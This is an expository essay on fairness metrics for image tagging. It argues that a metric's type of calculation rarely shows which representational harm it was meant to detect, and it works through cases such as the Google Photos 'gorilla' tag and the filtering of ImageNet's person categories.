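# Can a Fairness Metric for Image Tagging Show Which Representational Harm It Was Meant to Detect?

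## Image tagging, four kinds of harm and five kinds of metric

Image tagging is the task of labeling an image with words, or tags, that describe what is salient in it. Photo libraries use tags to group and search pictures, and search engines use them to find images by content as well as by the surrounding text. Tags also feed alt text, the written description of an image that a screen reader speaks aloud to a blind or low-vision user. Many of the pictures show people, so a tagger can describe some social groups worse than others, and researchers have devised many metrics to test whether it does. A metric here means a calculation whose tags, images, groups and comparison are all fixed. Researchers often present a bad score as proof of "bias" or "unfairness" without explaining whom it hurts or how. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted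 the existing metrics into five families and the harms into four types, and found that the families and types do not match one to one.

### What a tagger does

Microsoft's documentation page *Image tagging (version 4.0)* describes a commercial service that returns tags for thousands of objects, living beings, actions and kinds of scenery. It tags the furniture and the setting as well as the person in the foreground. A typical tagger response is a short list of words with a number beside each. One sample in Google Cloud's documentation lists *Street* (0.87), *Snapshot* (0.85), *Town* (0.85), *Night* (0.80) and *Alley* (0.71).

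Object recognition also attaches words to pictures, but it aims to find every object in the image, and often a machine uses the result. For example, a semi-autonomous car detects an obstacle and steers around it. Tagging, as Katzman and colleagues define it, aims to pick out what is salient, and it covers actions, facial expressions and social groups as well as objects. The tags are usually meant for people. Microsoft's *Overview* of its alt-text service, which the company will retire in September 2028, describes how screen readers pass image content on to their users, some of whom have no other access to the picture.

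Tagging an image means choosing a few words for a scene that contains hundreds of nameable things, and that choice involves a judgement about who and what matters. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a photograph of women suffragists marching that receives the tags *people*, *walking* and *street*. All three tags are correct, but a reader who had only the tags would not know that the picture shows a political protest, or that the marchers' gender was relevant to it.

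The definition by salience is somewhat idealised. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, a companion study with several of the same authors, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) group tagging with object detection as a task that aims to identify everything in an image, and observe that taggers in practice often return the tags with the highest confidence. Google Cloud defines two separate numbers for each tag, a "score" for confidence and a "topicality" for how relevant the tag is to the image as a whole, yet in the sample response above the two are identical for every tag, to eight decimal places. The tag *Snapshot*, for example, may well be a safe guess about a photograph without naming what matters most in it. When confidence is used in place of salience, developers still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier, when they choose the vocabulary, the training examples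 and the cut-off.

### Harm to a group's standing

Much of the early work on fairness in machine learning dealt with loans, jobs and housing. In a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach called the harm in these cases allocational, meaning that a system unfairly deprives people in some social groups of a resource or an opportunity. They distinguished it from representational harm, in which the way a system depicts or describes a social group harms the group's standing. Crawford used both terms in a keynote that year, and Gizmodo's report of the talk illustrates allocational harm with a bank whose AI keeps refusing mortgages to women. To show how one harm can lead to the other, Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. These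 advertisements cause representational harm as soon as they appear, because they associate Black people with crime, and they lead to allocational harm if an employer searches an applicant's name, sees one and hires someone else.

Image taggers seldom decide who gets loans or jobs, so most of the concern about them is about representational harm. Researchers on language systems have often written as if such harm matters only because of what it leads to later. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing and found that 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four offered a technique that addressed it. Some researchers justified studying stereotypes by imagined effects on, say, résumé filtering, but never measured those effects.

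Blodgett and colleagues draw on sociolinguistics and social psychology to argue that representational harms matter in their own right. In their account, a label for a group signals who belongs and where the group stands in a hierarchy, and widely repeated images of the group help justify keeping it there. Katzman and colleagues apply this idea to image tagging. They hold that a tagger causes representational harm when it helps to reproduce a social hierarchy by casting some groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. On this account, the harm affects all members of the group, including those whose photographs no system has ever processed. This makes it hard to observe, because there is no individual decision to examine, such as a rejected application.

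### The four types

Reifying means treating a social group as natural, fixed and visible from appearance. The standard example is a classifier that sorts every face into *man* or *woman*. However accurate it is, such a classifier relies on the assumptions that gender is visible in a photograph and that there are only two genders.

Stereotyping is repeating an over-generalised belief about a group, one that helps keep the group in a lower position, as when a tagger puts *nurse* on pictures of female doctors. Katzman and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A system that applies group tags ties visible features to groups, so that a snowboard makes *man* more likely. A system that applies other tags may tie features common in a group to an occupation, so that long hair makes *nurse* more likely. Even if every tag is correct, a system can stereotype by mostly giving men tags for their professions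 and women tags for their looks, because this presents work as the notable thing about men and appearance as the notable thing about women.

A system demeans a group when its tags suggest that members deserve less respect than other people. Racial epithets do this on any picture, while other words do it only in some contexts. For example, the tag *costume* is harmless on a photo of a Halloween party but belittling on a photo of a religious group's wedding clothes.

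Erasing is failing to recognise a group, or the attributes, objects and activities that are part of its identity. A tagger erases Judaism in this sense if it never applies the tag *menorah* to a menorah, perhaps because its vocabulary has words for Christian objects but none for this one. Katzman and colleagues also count the tagging of the suffragist photograph as erasure, because the tags omit the role of gender in what the marchers had suffered.

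They do not claim the list is complete. An earlier version, for the workshop *Beyond Fairness* (2021) at the computer vision conference CVPR, had five types. The extra one, which Wang and colleagues include when they restate the taxonomy, was denying people the opportunity to self-identify by imposing an identity category on them without their consent or even their knowledge. The 2023 paper reclassifies this as a harm to individuals, which follows from its definition of representational harm as a matter of the standing of groups. A person who is tagged *woman* but does not identify as one loses some personal autonomy even if the standing of every group stays the same.

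When a system imposes such tags in a regular pattern, though, Katzman and colleagues hold that any of the four group harms can result:

- The practice reifies the belief that group membership is visible.
- The visual cues behind the tags can perpetuate stereotypes.
- Misgendering someone can demean, and so can applying *women* accurately to white women but not to Black women.
- A vocabulary without a tag for non-binary people erases them.

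A group tag can also lead to allocational harm, because it makes people easier to find and so more exposed to surveillance or the loss of a job. The change from five types to four is partly a matter of classification, but it affects how one interprets a metric. A count of unwanted gender tags may be evidence of a wrong to the people in the photographs, to a group, or to both.

### The five measurement approaches

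A measurement approach is a family of metrics that share a basis. Each of the five approaches rests on a belief about how a tagger should behave, which gives a reason to call a score bad. An invented example helps distinguish them. A tagger is given 200 photographs of hospital staff, 100 of women and 100 of men, with 40 doctors in each group. It applies *doctor* to 18 of the women and 36 of the men, and all 54 are doctors.

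Incidence-based approaches check whether any item on a predefined list occurs. The list may contain forbidden tags, kinds of image that should carry no tags, or forbidden pairings of a tag with a kind of image. These approaches rest on the belief that the listed items are wrong in themselves, so even one occurrence is a problem. In the hospital case, an auditor might search the output for *girly*. Writing the list takes considerable historical and cultural knowledge, and any list is unlikely to be complete.

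Distribution-based approaches compare frequencies. The most familiar version compares how often a tag appears for different groups:

P(*doctor* tag | man) − P(*doctor* tag | woman) = 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18

One version of this metric compares the distributions of tags given to different groups, on the belief that different distributions portray the groups differently, which is harmful even when the tags are correct. A second version compares each group's share of the images in a training dataset with a reference, usually equal shares, on the belief that a system will work badly for groups that rarely appear in the dataset. A third compares a system's output with its training data, on the belief that a tagger should at least not widen the gaps in that data.

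Performance-based approaches compare how well the system works for different groups or kinds of image, and so they need to know the right answer for each picture. The belief is that a tagger should work equally well for everyone. Among the actual doctors in the example:

P(*doctor* tag | man, doctor) − P(*doctor* tag | woman, doctor) = 36/40 − 18/40 = 0.45

There can be a gap in frequency without a gap in performance. If the photographs had shown only 18 female doctors and 36 male ones, and the tagger had found all of them, the difference in frequency would still be 0.18 but the difference in performance would be zero. Arithmetic can't settle whether anything is wrong in that second case, because the answer depends on which belief one holds.

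In perturbation-based approaches, researchers alter something in the image and record whether the tags change. They have photographed people again in wigs, generated faces with different characteristics, and compared similarly composed pictures of male and female chief executives. The reasoning is that a tagger should not rely on accidental correlations in its training data, and that certain features, such as a face, should not determine certain tags, such as an occupation. Altering the set of images can also help clear a system of suspected unfairness. If a gap between groups shrinks once the auditor removes pictures with partly hidden faces, the hidden faces probably caused much of it.

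Internals-based approaches rest on the same two beliefs and look inside the model. Some use saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the choice of a tag. A map might show that the tag *doctor* depended on the person's hair and hardly at all on the stethoscope. Others test whether the model's internal representation of an image encodes gender even though its developers never meant it to apply gender tags.

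### From a number to a harm

These calculations use tags, images or the state of a model, none of which is itself a harm, so a conclusion such as "this system stereotypes women" is an inference. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought social scientists' vocabulary for such inferences to the study of computational systems. A construct is an abstraction that researchers can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They infer it from things they can observe, such as income, using a model that always involves assumptions. For example, inferring status from income alone would understate the status of an artist with large savings and a small income. Wang and colleagues treat the types of representational harm as constructs, which researchers can measure only through other, observable properties.

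Under-representation and misrepresentation describe what can be observed, rather than the harm. Under-representation means that a group or its objects appear less often than some stated reference, and misrepresentation means that a system describes them wrongly. Usage varies, however. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Crawford's 2017 framework listed under-representation as a type of representational harm alongside stereotyping and denigration. Separating the description from the harm helps because the same shortfall can amount to several of the four types of harm, or perhaps to none. A later taxonomy for language systems, *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), likewise separates what a system does from the effects.

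In *Person, Human, Neither* (2021), Pınar Barlas and colleagues checked whether commercial taggers gave 597 photographs of people any tag that acknowledges a human being. Four of the taggers left at least one photograph without such a tag; IBM's Watson missed one and Google's tagger missed 492. Photographs of women and of Black people lacked one more often, and those of Black women most often. This description is secure, since such a tag applied to every photograph. Barlas and colleagues described the omissions as dehumanisation, which is close to demeaning. But failing to recognise members of a group is also what erasing means, so the count of missing tags fits either harm.

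Construct validity concerns whether a measurement justifies a given interpretation. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from reliability, which concerns whether similar inputs yield similar results on different occasions. They treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, including whether the results look plausible, whether the calculation covers the whole construct, whether the measurement agrees with other sound measures of the same construct, and what follows from using it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies this scheme to language models that grade other systems' output.

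For harms this similar, the most important aspect is discriminant validity, the degree to which a measure of one construct does not also respond to another. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used the future cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Cost also depends on access to care, so the software was partly measuring access. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, a lower share than the known disparities in health would suggest.

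Two measures can correlate and still pass the test, since they should correlate as much as the constructs they measure do. A system may well demean a group that it also stereotypes, for example. But a metric for stereotyping fails the test if it rises just as readily when a system erases a group without stereotyping it.

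## The argument that a metric does not reveal its intended harm

Researchers who propose a fairness metric for image tagging often don't specify which harm it is meant to detect. Katzman and colleagues argue that the kind of calculation a metric uses is not enough to identify that harm.

### Two lists and a table

They started with research presented as measuring "unfairness", "bias" or "discrimination", excluding qualitative studies, and included metrics from other computer vision tasks if these would also work on tags. They sorted the metrics into the five approaches and drew up the four harms separately, so the two lists would not necessarily match.

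To answer it they crossed the lists in a table and looked for an example to put in each cell. If each approach served only one harm, five of the twenty cells would be full and fifteen empty. They filled all twenty. In condensed form, the examples are:

| Approach | Reifying | Stereotyping | Demeaning | Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Vocabulary has tags for races | Vocabulary has *boyish* and *girly* | Vocabulary has racial epithets | Vocabulary has *Bible* but neither *Quran* nor *Torah* |
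| Distribution | Gender tags vary with hair length | Men get job tags more often than others do | White people get *beautiful* more often than others do | Dishes from the Global North get their own names, those from the Global South only *food* |
| Performance | Gender tags look perfectly accurate | *Doctor* is more accurate for men | *Human* is more accurate for white people | Tags for objects are more accurate in the Global North |
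| Perturbation | A change in someone's looks changes the gender tag | Matching headshots of male and female politicians get different tags | Adding a cheongsam to a picture brings up *costume* | Adding an assistive device makes *person* disappear |
| Internals | Model encodes gender though it should give no gender tags | A mistaken *man* tag depends on a truck | *Janitor*, on a person of colour, depends on the face | *People*, on a group photo, ignores the wheelchair users |

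(The Global South is, roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A cheongsam is a close-fitting Chinese dress.)

Katzman and colleagues conclude that no approach is definitive, because each brings out a different facet of a harm. They advise using several approaches and interpreting each result in light of what its approach can reveal. They also conclude that nobody can infer from researchers' choice of approach which harm they meant to measure, unless the researchers make their reasoning explicit.

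### Down a column and along a row

Stereotyping is the only harm for which they discuss all five approaches in the text as well as in the table. The simplest check is to search for tags such as *boyish* and *girly*. This needs no information about who is in the pictures, but it misses stereotypes that a tagger conveys through neutral words. Comparing how often tags are applied to different groups can catch those, such as job tags for men and appearance tags for women. Comparing the accuracy of a tag such as *doctor* for men and for everyone else can distinguish a tagger that overlooks female doctors from a photo collection that contains few of them.

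Perturbation addresses another concern, that the tags differ because of other differences between the pictures. If the tags change between matched photographs of male and female chief executives, the setting is probably not the cause. Finally, a saliency map can show which part of an image influenced a model when it wrongly tagged a woman as *man*. In the table's example, that part was a truck, which suggests that the model associates trucks with men. A count of wrong tags would have recorded the error but not this possible cause.

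None of these approaches is definitive, because a tagger can pass some checks and fail others. Its vocabulary might not include *girly*, and it might recognise male and female doctors equally accurately, yet it could still mention men's jobs and women's looks.

The distribution row shows the opposite pattern, with one kind of arithmetic serving four harms. In each cell, an auditor takes the share of one set of images that receives a tag and subtracts the share of another set:

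- For reifying, the sets are people with long and short hair and the tags are for gender. A large gap means that the tagger treats hair as a sign of gender.
- For stereotyping, the sets are men and people of other genders, and the tags are for jobs.
- For demeaning, the sets are white people and other racial groups. If *beautiful* goes more often to white people, the tagger casts the others as worthy of less esteem.
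- For erasing, the sets are dishes from the Global North and the Global South, and the auditor counts how often a dish gets its own name.

Suppose the gap is 0.30 for all four harms. A reader can then tell the harms apart only by looking at the tags and the pictures. In the performance row, even the direction of a bad result varies, since the warning sign is a gap in accuracy for three of the harms but apparently perfect performance for reifying.

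### Several metrics, several harms and one intention

The table's columns show that one harm has several metrics, which can make results hard to compare. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), three metrics for stereotyping use incomparable methods and scales, and none sets a clear threshold for what is acceptable. But the number of metrics for a harm does not affect whether a reader can recognise their target, just as the existence of several kinds of thermometer does not stop people from recognising what each one is for.

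The rows show that the same approach is used to detect several harms, so the intended harm can't be inferred from the approach alone. Someone who knows only that a study compared frequencies can't rule out any of the four harms.

The claim that a score does not show what the metric's designer intended is a further one. The reader usually knows the tags, images and approach of the metric that produced the score, and these may reveal the intention.

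The designer's intention is also separate from the harm that a tagger does. In the hospital example, an auditor might say that the gap in accuracy between male and female doctors measures stereotyping. We would then know what the auditor meant to measure, but not why the tagger missed more of the women, who may have been wearing surgical masks more often.

BBQ is a benchmark, or standard test, intended to measure social bias in language models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other tests of bias. BBQ's accuracy score may therefore mostly measure something other than social bias, even though its purpose was well known.

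### How often readers have to guess

Katzman and colleagues point out that research on language technology also has unclear motives. In the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 23 of the 146 papers gave only a vague motivation or none. About a third expressed no apparent ethical concern and were often motivated by performance instead. Papers on the same task could use "bias" to mean different things. For example, several studies found that language tools work less well on text with features of African-American English. Some reported only this gap in performance. Others, which dealt with software that flags offensive posts, added that the errors could give people a low opinion of the dialect or get its speakers' posts removed.

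In the same survey, Blodgett and colleagues categorised every paper's technique, even when the paper had no clear motivation. They counted 58 papers with a technique for stereotyping but only 50 that gave stereotyping as a motive, so in at least eight cases they recognised the target from the technique. That counts against the claim that a metric never reveals its intended harm. But their categories were coarse. They grouped all other representational harms together, including demeaning and erasing, because most of the papers concerned had neither motivations nor techniques clear enough to sort further.

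The same problem arose in a larger survey with even broader types of harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics and found that many fitted more than one type. Comparisons of errors or outcomes between groups appeared under representational harm, allocational harm and poor quality of service. They assigned these measures according to how the original papers had framed them. They did not test whether a reader could have guessed the framing from the calculation, but they evidently didn't think the calculation was a good enough guide.

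### The missing *person* tag

The strongest evidence in the table concerns the omission that Barlas and colleagues counted, in which no tag acknowledges the person in a photograph. Two cells list versions of this omission under different harms. The table classes it as demeaning when a tagger applies *human* more accurately to white people than to other racial groups, and as erasing when a tagger stops applying *person* after an auditor edits an assistive device into the picture. Wang and colleagues, who all worked on the table too, treat differences in whether captions mention the people in a picture as a sign of demeaning.

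The two cells use different methods and concern different groups. But an auditor could easily apply each method to the other group, by comparing the accuracy of the tag *person* for people with and without wheelchairs, or by editing skin tone and checking whether the tag *human* disappears. It would then be impossible to tell from either calculation which heading it belonged under.

The table's choice is reasonable up to a point, but defending it requires knowing how the world has treated each group, and an auditor has to supply that knowledge from outside the metric. Racists have long denied that Black people are fully human, so a missing *human* tag repeats a familiar insult. Disabled people often complain of being overlooked, though they have met with plenty of contempt too.

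### The argument in terms of probability

The trouble with the missing tag is that both harms predict it. Katzman and colleagues offer no formula for this, so the one here is an addition to their argument, with invented numbers. A score *s* favours harm A over harm B only if it is more probable under A than under B:

P(s | A) > P(s | B)

The ratio of the two probabilities determines how much the score should change a reader's mind:

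P(A | s) / P(B | s) = [P(s | A) / P(s | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last term is the reader's odds of one harm against the other before seeing the score, and the left-hand side is those odds after seeing it.

Let *s* be a gap of at least ten percentage points in how often a tagger applies the tag *person* to photographs of disabled and non-disabled people. Suppose that 80 per cent of taggers that demean disabled people without erasing them show *s*, as do 80 per cent of those that erase them without demeaning them and 10 per cent of those that do neither. The likelihood ratio between demeaning and erasing is then 80/80 = 1, so observing *s* does not change the odds between them. The ratio between either harm and no harm is 80/10 = 8, so observing *s* makes the odds of that harm, relative to no harm, eight times higher.

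A reader might start with a 20 per cent probability that the tagger demeans people, 20 per cent that it erases them and 60 per cent that it does neither, leaving aside taggers that do both. After seeing the gap, the reader should revise these to about 42, 42 and 16 per cent. The score is therefore good evidence that the tagger causes one of the two harms, but it does not help the reader tell which.

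A different observation could distinguish demeaning taggers from erasing ones. Suppose that 60 per cent of demeaning taggers also put belittling words on these photographs, but only 15 per cent of erasing taggers do. If an auditor finds such words, the odds become 4 to 1 that the tagger is demeaning, provided that within each kind the words are no more common among taggers with the gap than among those without it.

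*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns a related comparison into a statistical test of whether an algorithm's predictions fit the intended outcome better than one it should not track. For a tool that diagnoses depression, the test can check whether the predictions fit depression better than anxiety, which often occurs with it. Running the test requires records of both outcomes for the same people. Nobody has a comparable set of taggers already sorted into those that demean and those that erase, so auditors have to argue for the probabilities.

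### From approaches to complete metrics

A designer's choice of metric can reveal a good deal about which harm it was meant to detect. An auditor who searches a vocabulary for *girly*, for example, is much more likely to be concerned with stereotyping than with erasing. The table can't show otherwise, because every cell has its own tags and images. It shows that some incidence-based metric can detect each harm, but not that the search for *girly* can detect all four. Katzman and colleagues' conclusion is about approaches, and it holds for them. It needs a separate argument to cover a complete metric, including its tags and images.

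The best reply comes from *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021), which labelled 43 bias measures for language systems with the harms they capture. Each measure consists of a metric and the dataset it runs on, and many received several labels. One measure, for example, compares the emotional tone that software assigns to sentences about different groups. Some of its sentences test for the stereotype of the "Angry Black Woman". Others test for what the paper classes as dehumanisation, where the software does not allow members of a group the same range of emotions as everyone else. A single score covers both, so a metric can leave its intended harm unclear even when its dataset is specified.

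A reader might still learn more from the dataset, as Dev and colleagues did when they separated the two harms in this example by reading the sentences. In another case, researchers took a test of how well software links pronouns to names and replaced its gendered words with neutral ones. The original compared performance for men and women, while the rewritten version could also reveal erasure of non-binary people, although the task had not changed. Dev and colleagues observe that when a system chooses from a limited set of outputs, the harm that a measure captures depends largely on its dataset. Taggers usually choose from a fixed vocabulary, so the same is probably true of their metrics, and a reader who wants to know which harm a metric targets should look at the images and tags before the score. The harm labels are a matter of judgement, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations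 are possible.

The claim that no complete metric reveals which harm it was meant to detect is therefore too strong. It is wrong for metrics that involve the tag *girly*, though it is nearly right for those that involve a missing *person* tag.

### Examples and experiments

The cells of the table are illustrations. Some restate published findings, such as the one about men's job tags, but the table contains no measurements. One convincing example for each harm is enough to show that nobody can deduce the harm from the approach. The examples do not show whether a reader could make a good guess, because Katzman and colleagues do not count how often researchers use each approach for each harm. If nine out of ten studies that compare frequencies were about stereotyping, "stereotyping" would be a good guess even if the row had an example for every harm.

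Illustrations also cannot show whether metrics for different harms give different results in practice. Social scientists have been able to test this kind of question since 1959 with the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They measure every concept by every method and examine the correlations. Measurements of the same concept should agree strongly even when the methods differ, and more strongly than measurements of different concepts. The twenty-cell table has the same layout but lacks the correlations. Calculating them would require running all twenty metrics on many taggers. The correlations would then show whether the five metrics for stereotyping rank the taggers similarly.

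Desai and colleagues adapted this design to their 56 benchmarks, which do not pair concepts with methods as neatly as the original design requires. Rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. If the same were true of image taggers, two metrics that compare frequencies but target different harms might correlate more strongly than two metrics for stereotyping. That result would support the argument more firmly than examples do, but it remains a conjecture.

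Correlations would also need interpreting. *Position* (2025), which treats evaluating generative AI as a social science measurement problem, explains that when two instruments use different definitions, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the definitions or from how researchers turned them into calculations.

### Are the harms themselves too similar?

Perhaps the metrics are fine and the four harms overlap because their definitions are loose. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* gives this objection some support. It removes reifying from the list, on the grounds that reifying is a consequence of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing and not a fourth thing that a system does. It also defines the other three more tightly:

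- Stereotyping presents a group's members as alike and as different from other people, and treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member.
- Demeaning also sets a group apart and takes power from it, but doesn't treat any trait as a mark of membership.
- Erasing ignores differences between people or groups that matter socially.

The resulting taxonomy puts comparisons of people to animals or objects under demeaning, and failures to recognise individuals or groups under erasing. A missing *person* tag would therefore probably count as erasing, whoever is in the photograph.

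Tighter definitions help, but much of the problem remains. Without the reifying column, the table still has fifteen full cells. The new definitions also apply to single outputs, such as a sentence or a tag. The taxonomy's stated focus is whether particular behaviours occur, which leaves out comparisons of distribution and performance. A gap of 0.30 between two groups is a pattern across thousands of outputs, each of which may be unobjectionable, so a rule for classifying single outputs does not determine which harm the gap belongs under.

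Some of the overlap between the harms is probably real. Dev and colleagues note that people can express dehumanisation tacitly, by treating a group as not worth including. If a tagger leaves wheelchair users out of its description of a group photo for that reason, the omission both erases and demeans them, and a metric that responds to both harms is working correctly.

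## The gorilla tag in Google Photos and counts of forbidden tags

A missing *person* tag fits two harms about equally well. A tag that should never have appeared looks like an easier case. In the best-known example, from June 2015, software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised. Its chief social architect, Yonatan Zunger, said the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015).

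### Blocking the word

Google stopped the app from applying *gorilla* to anything and promised a longer-term solution. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that the block was still in place. The magazine tested the app on 40,000 images, including many of animals. Searches found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for *gorilla*, *chimp*, *chimpanzee* or *monkey*, and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. *Baboon* and *orangutan* still worked. MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) noted that Cloud Vision, the tagging service that Google sells to developers, could still tag gorillas correctly. Google apparently couldn't be sure, though, that the Photos app would never again tag a person as a gorilla.

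Five years later, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported a smaller test of 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. The only primates it could find were lemurs. The block had probably widened since 2018, though the two tests used different pictures. Apple's photo app performed much the same and returned results for *gorilla* only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Two former employees traced the original error to training data with too few photographs of Black people, which blocking a word does not fix.

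The 2023 test appears to be the latest one published, and the app has changed since. Google began offering a search based on its Gemini models in 2024 and, after complaints, promised an easier way to return to the older search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). The 2023 result may not hold for either version of the search.

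### A list and a count

An incidence-based metric counts how often the forbidden tags, kinds of image or pairings on a list turn up. Researchers have used such counts on captions too, for instance to look for demeaning words. For a tagger's output, one formula covers all three kinds of item:

count = number of times the tagger applies a tag *t* to an image of kind *k*, where (*t*, *k*) is on the list

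The list of forbidden tags pairs a racial epithet with every kind of image, because the epithet is wrong on any image. It pairs any kind of image that should have no tags with every tag, and it pairs *gorilla* only with photographs of people.

Suppose a library holds 30 photographs of gorillas and 1,000 of people, and the app applies the tag *gorilla* to 28 of the gorilla photographs and two of the photographs of people. Counting every use of the tag gives 30, 28 of them correct. An auditor wants to count only the two photographs of people, but to do that the auditor must already know what each picture shows.

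The tag "gorilla" and the photograph of two friends are each unobjectionable alone. Katzman and colleagues class the pairing as demeaning because racists have long likened Black people to gorillas. The output doesn't contain that history, so whoever writes the list of forbidden tags has to supply it. Zunger's remark about dogs shows why the history matters. Labeling a white person as a dog is the same technical error, and a list that forbade all animal tags on people would count both errors equally. But the dog label does not repeat a long-standing insult to white people as a group.

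Even a true tag can belong on a list of forbidden tags. Kayser-Bril's article for the campaigning research group AlgorithmWatch, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, describes two versions of a cartoon that differed in the characters' skin tone. Google's tagging service applied *mammal* only to the version with darker skin. All humans are mammals, so a search for false tags would have missed this difference. Kayser-Bril connects the tagging with eighteenth- and nineteenth-century scholars who held that non-white people had a separate origin, and with exhibitions that displayed non-white people alongside animals.

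### A thermometer tagged as a gun

AlgorithmWatch tested the same Google service in April 2020. Kayser-Bril recounts in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* that the service tagged a thermometer as a *gun* in a dark-skinned hand and as a *tool* in a light-skinned one. The testers used the same photograph for both, laying a lighter colour over the hand to make the second image. Google apologised and adjusted the service, which now applies *gun* only at high confidence. Google also said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (2020).

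An auditor could add this error to the list by pairing *gun* with pictures of dark-skinned people holding something harmless. Each occurrence would raise the count by one but could be evidence of two harms. The tag repeats the stereotype that Black people are armed and dangerous, and it demeans the person in the picture by presenting them as a threat.

Further evidence could separate stereotyping from demeaning. If the service mistakes thermometers for guns equally often in light-skinned hands, as Google's reply might suggest, it has probably not learned to associate guns with Black people. That would weaken the case for stereotyping, although a reader who already believed in the association might still take the tag as confirmation. Testing this would take many matched photographs, because a coloured overlay changes a picture's contrast as well as the person's apparent race. To find out whether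 the tag demeans, an auditor would do better to ask people what they think it implies about the person holding the thermometer.

Katzman and colleagues call the gorilla label demeaning, while Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who supported removing the tag, told The New York Times that the danger was "perpetuating harmful stereotypes". Both were describing the same error, and a count of it would be the same under either description.

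### Two reasons for deleting people from ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that researchers have used since 2009 to train image recognition models. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, and 2,832 of the categories describe people. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues filtered these 2,832 categories in two steps.

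Yang and colleagues first asked 12 graduate students to flag any category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or sensitive, meaning it could offend if misapplied. The Art Newspaper (2019) put the count at 438 offensive categories and 1,155 sensitive ones. Online workers then rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for how easily each brought a picture to mind. Yang and colleagues advised against training models on any category that averaged below 4.

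| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| People in ImageNet | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both steps | 158 | 133,697 |

Both steps produce a list of forbidden categories, and an auditor who counted them would add one for a slur and one for *Bahamian*, though the two are forbidden for different reasons. A slur demeans the people it names. *Bahamian* is a polite word, but Yang and colleagues give it as an example of a category that photographs can't convey. The pictures mostly show people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A model trained on them would treat nationality as visible, which is reifying, and the costume as typical of Bahamians, which comes close to stereotyping. A tagger that used some other categories in the second group, such as *demographer* and *policyholder*,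 would be guessing, but these categories don't seem to involve any of the four harms.

A reader with only the list of deletions could pick out the slurs but would often guess wrong about the rest. For example, the students had already flagged *Zen Buddhist* as sensitive, but it seems to have failed the second test because nobody can see a person's beliefs in a photograph.

Measuring accuracy would not have identified the misleading categories either. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories, and it scored 89 per cent on *ancient*, defined as a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from pictures of people. The ratings also had faults. Raters gave *daughter* a perfect 5, perhaps because those with daughters could picture one easily, though a photograph rarely shows whose daughter someone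 is.

ImageNet (2021) removed the filtered categories from the version on its website. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that one of the remaining categories, *rapper*, contained only pictures of Black men. The word is inoffensive and easy to picture, so it had passed both tests. They also found that 25,593 images from deleted categories remained under other labels, including some that had moved from *cover girl* to *G-string*. An auditor who searched the new version for the forbidden categories would count zero and miss these problems. Few models benefited from the filtering. Of the 65 that Luccioni and Crawford checked, 20 dated from after the new version's release, but only one had used it.

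### When the count falls to zero

Deleting a tag immediately brings its count to zero, whatever the model has learned. Deleting *gorilla* had only a small downside. Some users couldn't find their pictures from the zoo, but gorillas are not a social group, so the deletion did not erase any social group in the sense used here.

Deleting a tag does more harm when the tag names a group or something bound up with its identity. Suppose a tagger applies *hijab* correctly to 90 of 100 photographs of women wearing one, and wrongly to ten photographs of people with towels on their heads. Someone might reasonably find the ten wrong tags demeaning to Muslims. If the developers delete the tag, the number of wrong tags falls from ten to zero, but the number of hijabs left untagged rises from ten to 100. A metric for demeaning harms that counted only wrong tags would give the tagger a perfect score after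 the deletion.

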